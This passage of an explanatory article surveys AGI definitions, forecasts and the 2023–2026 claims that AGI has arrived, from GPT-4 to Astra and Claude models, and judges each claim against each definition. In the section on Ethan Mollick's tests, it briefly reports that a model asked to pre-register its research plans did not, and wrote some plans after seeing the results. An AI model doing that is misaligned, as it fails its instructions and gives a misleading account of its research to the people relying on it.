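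The gaps between separate surveys can't be broken down this way, because too much changes at once. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work and lets machines cost more than people, both of which should make its date earlier than AI Impacts'. Its panelists also answered more than a year later, after forecasts had been moving earlier. Yet their date is 2050, while AI Impacts' date for every task is 2042. The institute's higher standard of human performance and the need for its panel to agree may each explain part of the difference, or the panelists may simply expect slower progress.

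The Cybernews median is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. The Cybernews definition is far less demanding, which probably explains much of the gap, but its respondents were also different people and answered after Astra's release. They were split on whether AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, with 52.4% thinking it would.

Some of the earliest predicted dates are for milestones that don't match any of these definitions of AGI. The title of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, as listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), says that an "intelligence explosion" now looks likely in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks an AI able to fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to exist that year. He distinguishes this from an AI that can do all digital tasks, and warns that people who talk about "timelines" often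 mean different milestones. Someone could therefore forecast automated AI research in 2027 and the automation of every occupation much later, although anyone who expects such research to speed up everything else would probably put the two dates close together.

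## Claims that AGI has arrived, judged by each definition

Researchers and executives have claimed since 2023 that AGI has arrived. Most left the term undefined or chose a definition their critics rejected, so critics often argue more about the definition than about the AI systems.

### Claims about early language models

In March 2023, a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The team used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, and acknowledged that it planned poorly and kept nothing it learned after a session ended. "Sparks" was a reasonable word, since GPT-4 had some of the listed abilities but not others. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed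 about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about whether this counted as general intelligence.

Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that AGI was already here. They judged by generality alone, pointing out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was primitive by later standards but could run any kind of calculation.

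Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument to Musser in September 2026, calling language an "AGI-complete" task. Once a system has mastered language, he says, people can ask it to do an open-ended set of things. But a person who loses the ability to speak through brain damage may still be able to do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

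Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better, which is a standard well above human level. Ben Goertzel complained that Astra lacks a creative spark. Neither objection refutes Agüera y Arcas, who claims only that the models are general. But his claim is hard to refute mainly because a system can meet his standard so easily. If any broadly useful system counts as AGI, however badly it performs, then knowing that a system is AGI is almost no help in judging what it can be trusted to do.

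### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI has arrived is a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. They argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor every human ability. People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet they all make mistakes and lack most skills. A surgeon who can't read music or speak a second language is still generally intelligent, so similar gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine.

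This is a strong objection to definitions that most people would fail, including the 100% threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues set. However, the surgeon could learn to read music. People can learn most of the skills they lack, but a model may be unable to learn and retain some of the skills it lacks. The argument is therefore stronger against definitions that require a long list of skills than against definitions based on learning.

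Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations. They argue that recent claims replace this with success on benchmarks or the ability to do paid work, partly for commercial reasons. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already largely about replacing people in industry and war.

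They also object to judging intelligence by behavior alone. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

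This objection is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as one of the original standards, because that definition judges an agent only by its behavior. The news study is still useful evidence, since overconfidence is a fault in behavior and could cause problems at work.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote their reply before Astra, whose results on unfamiliar games weaken their claim that current systems can't cope with novelty. Their observation that models depend on people to set tasks and check the results still applies to much of what models do. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, so it is weak evidence about intelligence.

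The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses the philosopher Edward Feser's argument that the *Nature* commentators' definition of intelligence is itself inadequate.

### Declarations from Nvidia and OpenAI

Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had been achieved came with a definition of sorts. On a podcast published on March 23, 2026, Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take AI to innovate, find customers and manage a team well enough to build a billion-dollar company, according to Noqta's *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate* (2026). Huang answered that it already could. R&D World calls his working definition modest because the company could be a single app that became briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

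This is an economic definition with a very low threshold. If a million agents each released an app with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%. One success would therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent can run a business. TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw. Their popularity doesn't show that any agent had built such a company.

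Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, although unevenly. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer and let others decide whether they agreed.

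Accounts differ on whether Brockman defined AGI at the launch. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which the article wrongly attributes to the company's charter. A report by the AGI Society says he specified no definition, test or threshold. Both could be right, because the phrase doesn't specify which humans AGI must surpass or at what.

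The best case for Brockman's claim applies his criterion from the spring to Astra's performance on computer tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. That score is impressive but some way short of success at "almost any" task.

Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

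Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such a failure would show that Astra doesn't match every human ability, but according to the *Nature* comment, AGI doesn't have to. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim because she said no definition is stable enough to judge it by, which would also make it impossible to show that Astra isn't AGI.

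### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (September 10, 2026) found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with many that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot college student test, Nilsson's employment test and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, along with newer benchmarks for robots, video games and self-driving cars.

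The report relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of new trials with Astra for both the imitation game and the Lovelace test. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The report says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra also couldn't take the coffee and college tests without a robot.

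Astra's scores on modern benchmarks vary widely. The report lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalize and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would make it look more general than it is.

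### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus prefers a test he agreed to before any of the 2026 claims. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks, slightly shortened here, fall into three groups by difficulty.

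- Four that ordinary adults might manage: follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel equally well; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; and learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two for experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
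- Four at the limit of human ability: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The bet leaves out physical tasks. Developers can't split the work among ten unrelated systems, but they may adapt a system to each task within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. Judges whom both men accept will decide the result.

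Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000 on whether AI will succeed at eight tasks by the end of 2027. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men pledged to give their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charity.

Forrester complains that Marcus helped write Hendrycks's definition and then shifted the debate to the bet's ten tasks, several of which describe something closer to superintelligence. The bet actually came ten months before Hendrycks's paper, but the objection to the tasks' difficulty is fair. A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the last four, and hardly any person could do even one of those. Success would be good evidence of AGI, but a system could fall short and still be at least as capable as any one person.

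When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. On September 6 he estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Both are one skeptic's estimates rather than trial results. The video game task is the most plausible candidate because Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, although that benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Translating proofs is another candidate, but Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system would have to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

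### Claims about later models

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

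The proof itself is well supported. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers. Williams (2026) describes these checks in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and reports that the proof was originally 17 million lines long.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because Alpöge guided the work for months and an AGI wouldn't have needed him. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude could do a mathematician's whole job or meet any definition of AGI that requires autonomy. It is a weaker argument against general intelligence, since talented graduate students need supervisors too. Marcus also found the 250,000-page proof inelegant,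 but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

Yann LeCun replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. One reader responded that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. This raises the same issue as pretraining, which is whether to count earlier learning when measuring how quickly a skill is acquired. LeCun's example matters for definitions that include physical skills, but not for those limited to work at a computer.

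Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, stated his definition before testing a model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, which also involve dealing with other people.

Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, several long projects. From a single prompt, the model turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. When Mollick asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and designed a newsletter about upcoming public building projects, using agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before the model could try to run the business.

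The model also wrote an economics paper, which estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the research design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked the model to register its plans publicly in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

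He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, with its remaining weaknesses mostly in taste and judgment. For example, it built a dreary website about poetry and did not identify it as dreary. His account is more informative than a claim without supporting detail, but it is one person's assessment of a few projects. He had no human experts do the same work for comparison, and he admits that nobody has fully checked the paper.

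### Verdicts under each definition

The table gives the best available evidence under each definition, using models later than Astra where someone has tested them. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from the evidence but that no cited source has given for these models.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict | Whose verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level | Language models handle tasks nobody trained them for | AGI by 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A minimum level of performance |
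| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels in one set-up | Not shown to be AGI | ARC Prize | Tests of skills that take months to learn |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | No verdict | Inferred | A usable test and a human score |
| Every ability of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Probably not AGI | Inferred | Scores for newer models, especially for lasting memory |
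| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | High scores in math, office work and coding | Barely "competent" AGI | Forrester, whose term matches Morris and colleagues' level | An agreed list of tasks, with results from skilled adults |
| Most experts at most computer tasks | Fable 5.2's projects | "Almost" AGI | One Useful Thing | Blind comparisons with experts |
| Most valuable work, physical work included | Good results on self-contained office tasks | Not shown to be AGI | Inferred | Trials in whole jobs, and capable robots |
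| Most valuable cognitive work | The same | Undecided | Inferred | Trials in whole jobs |
| Eight of ten tasks | An estimate of one or two for Astra | Not yet | Marcus | A trial with judges |

The inference about the well-educated adult is fairly safe, because a model that falls short in any one of the ten domains misses 100%. Lasting memory is still the most likely gap. Fable 5.2, released in November, has built-in knowledge only up to June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so it had to get anything newer from outside its parameters. Good notes might earn it some credit, but Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds.

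The verdict on cognitive work is much less certain, because published benchmarks mainly test self-contained tasks rather than whole jobs. In Anthropic's own comparison on AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Neither score measures how much paid work the models could take over.

### Who may decide

No regulator certifies AGI, and Brockman's invitation to let users decide for themselves would lead to conflicting verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, who researches business innovation, proposes auditing the definitions before anyone applies them. He argues that whoever sets the definition also chooses when "we have arrived" becomes true, which can affect company valuations, regulation and public research budgets.

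A user of Aguilera Briones's framework first scores each definition on five criteria for how suitable it is for settling a public claim. The scores are ordinal, so they rank the definitions without measuring how much better one is than another. The scoring should follow the same procedure for every definition and expose each one's hidden parameters. The user then audits each definition by asking who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify that result, and who may later revise the definition. An author with a stake in the verdict isn't necessarily wrong, but Aguilera Briones compares the situation to a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

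The audit questions are easy to try out. The answers below are inferred from what the organizations have published.

| Question | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize's definition | Hendrycks and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A company building AGI | An organization that runs AGI benchmarks | 33 researchers, executives and investors |
| What might they gain? | Publicity and investment from a "yes" | Continued demand for tests from a "not yet" | Mixed, since the group includes AI investors and Marcus |
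| Who certifies a result? | Nobody, now that the contract with Microsoft has no AGI clause | ARC Prize | Nobody in particular |
| Can outsiders check? | Not without first agreeing on a list of work | Partly, because most of the games are private | Yes, but two graders may disagree |
| Who can revise it? | OpenAI | ARC Prize | The authors |

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that the systems met definitions based on task performance, but not those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or skill acquisition. He couldn't reach an answer under the economic definition because he had no evidence that AI was replacing workers. People who think AGI isn't a useful category reject the question.

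Unsurprisingly, the claim meets only the definition based on task performance, which comes close to restating the claim. It fails the skill-acquisition definition, but that verdict would need newer evidence today, because the cited evidence includes a 2025 ARC-AGI-2 score that leading models have since far surpassed.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and he says other people need to apply the framework before anyone can call it validated. Two scorers might well disagree about how suitable a definition is. The audit of interests depends less on his judgment, because authorship and investments are on record.

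Critics also have interests that could affect their judgment. Marcus, for example, has a public reputation as a skeptic, which the arrival of AGI could damage. When Astra was released, he complained that enthusiasts had received early access and skeptics hadn't. That matters for any verdict, because the people who test a new model first shape what everyone else hears about it. Marcus's bet with Brundage handles conflicting interests better than the public argument does, because the two men agreed in advance on the tasks, the threshold and how to choose the judges.

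### What companies gain or lose by declaring AGI

Nvidia had a financial interest in Huang's September announcement. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra, and Huang said in the same post that another 400,000 chips would come online next. He was replying to Crusoe's chief executive, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there and was raising about $3 billion at the time. The Next Web observes that lenders would find a birthplace of AGI more appealing than a site that hosts a language model. Huang's claim may still be true, but it adds little to the evidence from published test results.

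OpenAI has more mixed incentives to declare AGI. A declaration no longer reduces what it owes Microsoft, since the two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. It still brings attention and may help OpenAI sell Astra, but it gives critics a definite claim to test, and any failure on a simple task becomes news. It could also strengthen the case for regulation. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI's official account listed Astra's benchmark results without using the term AGI. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".
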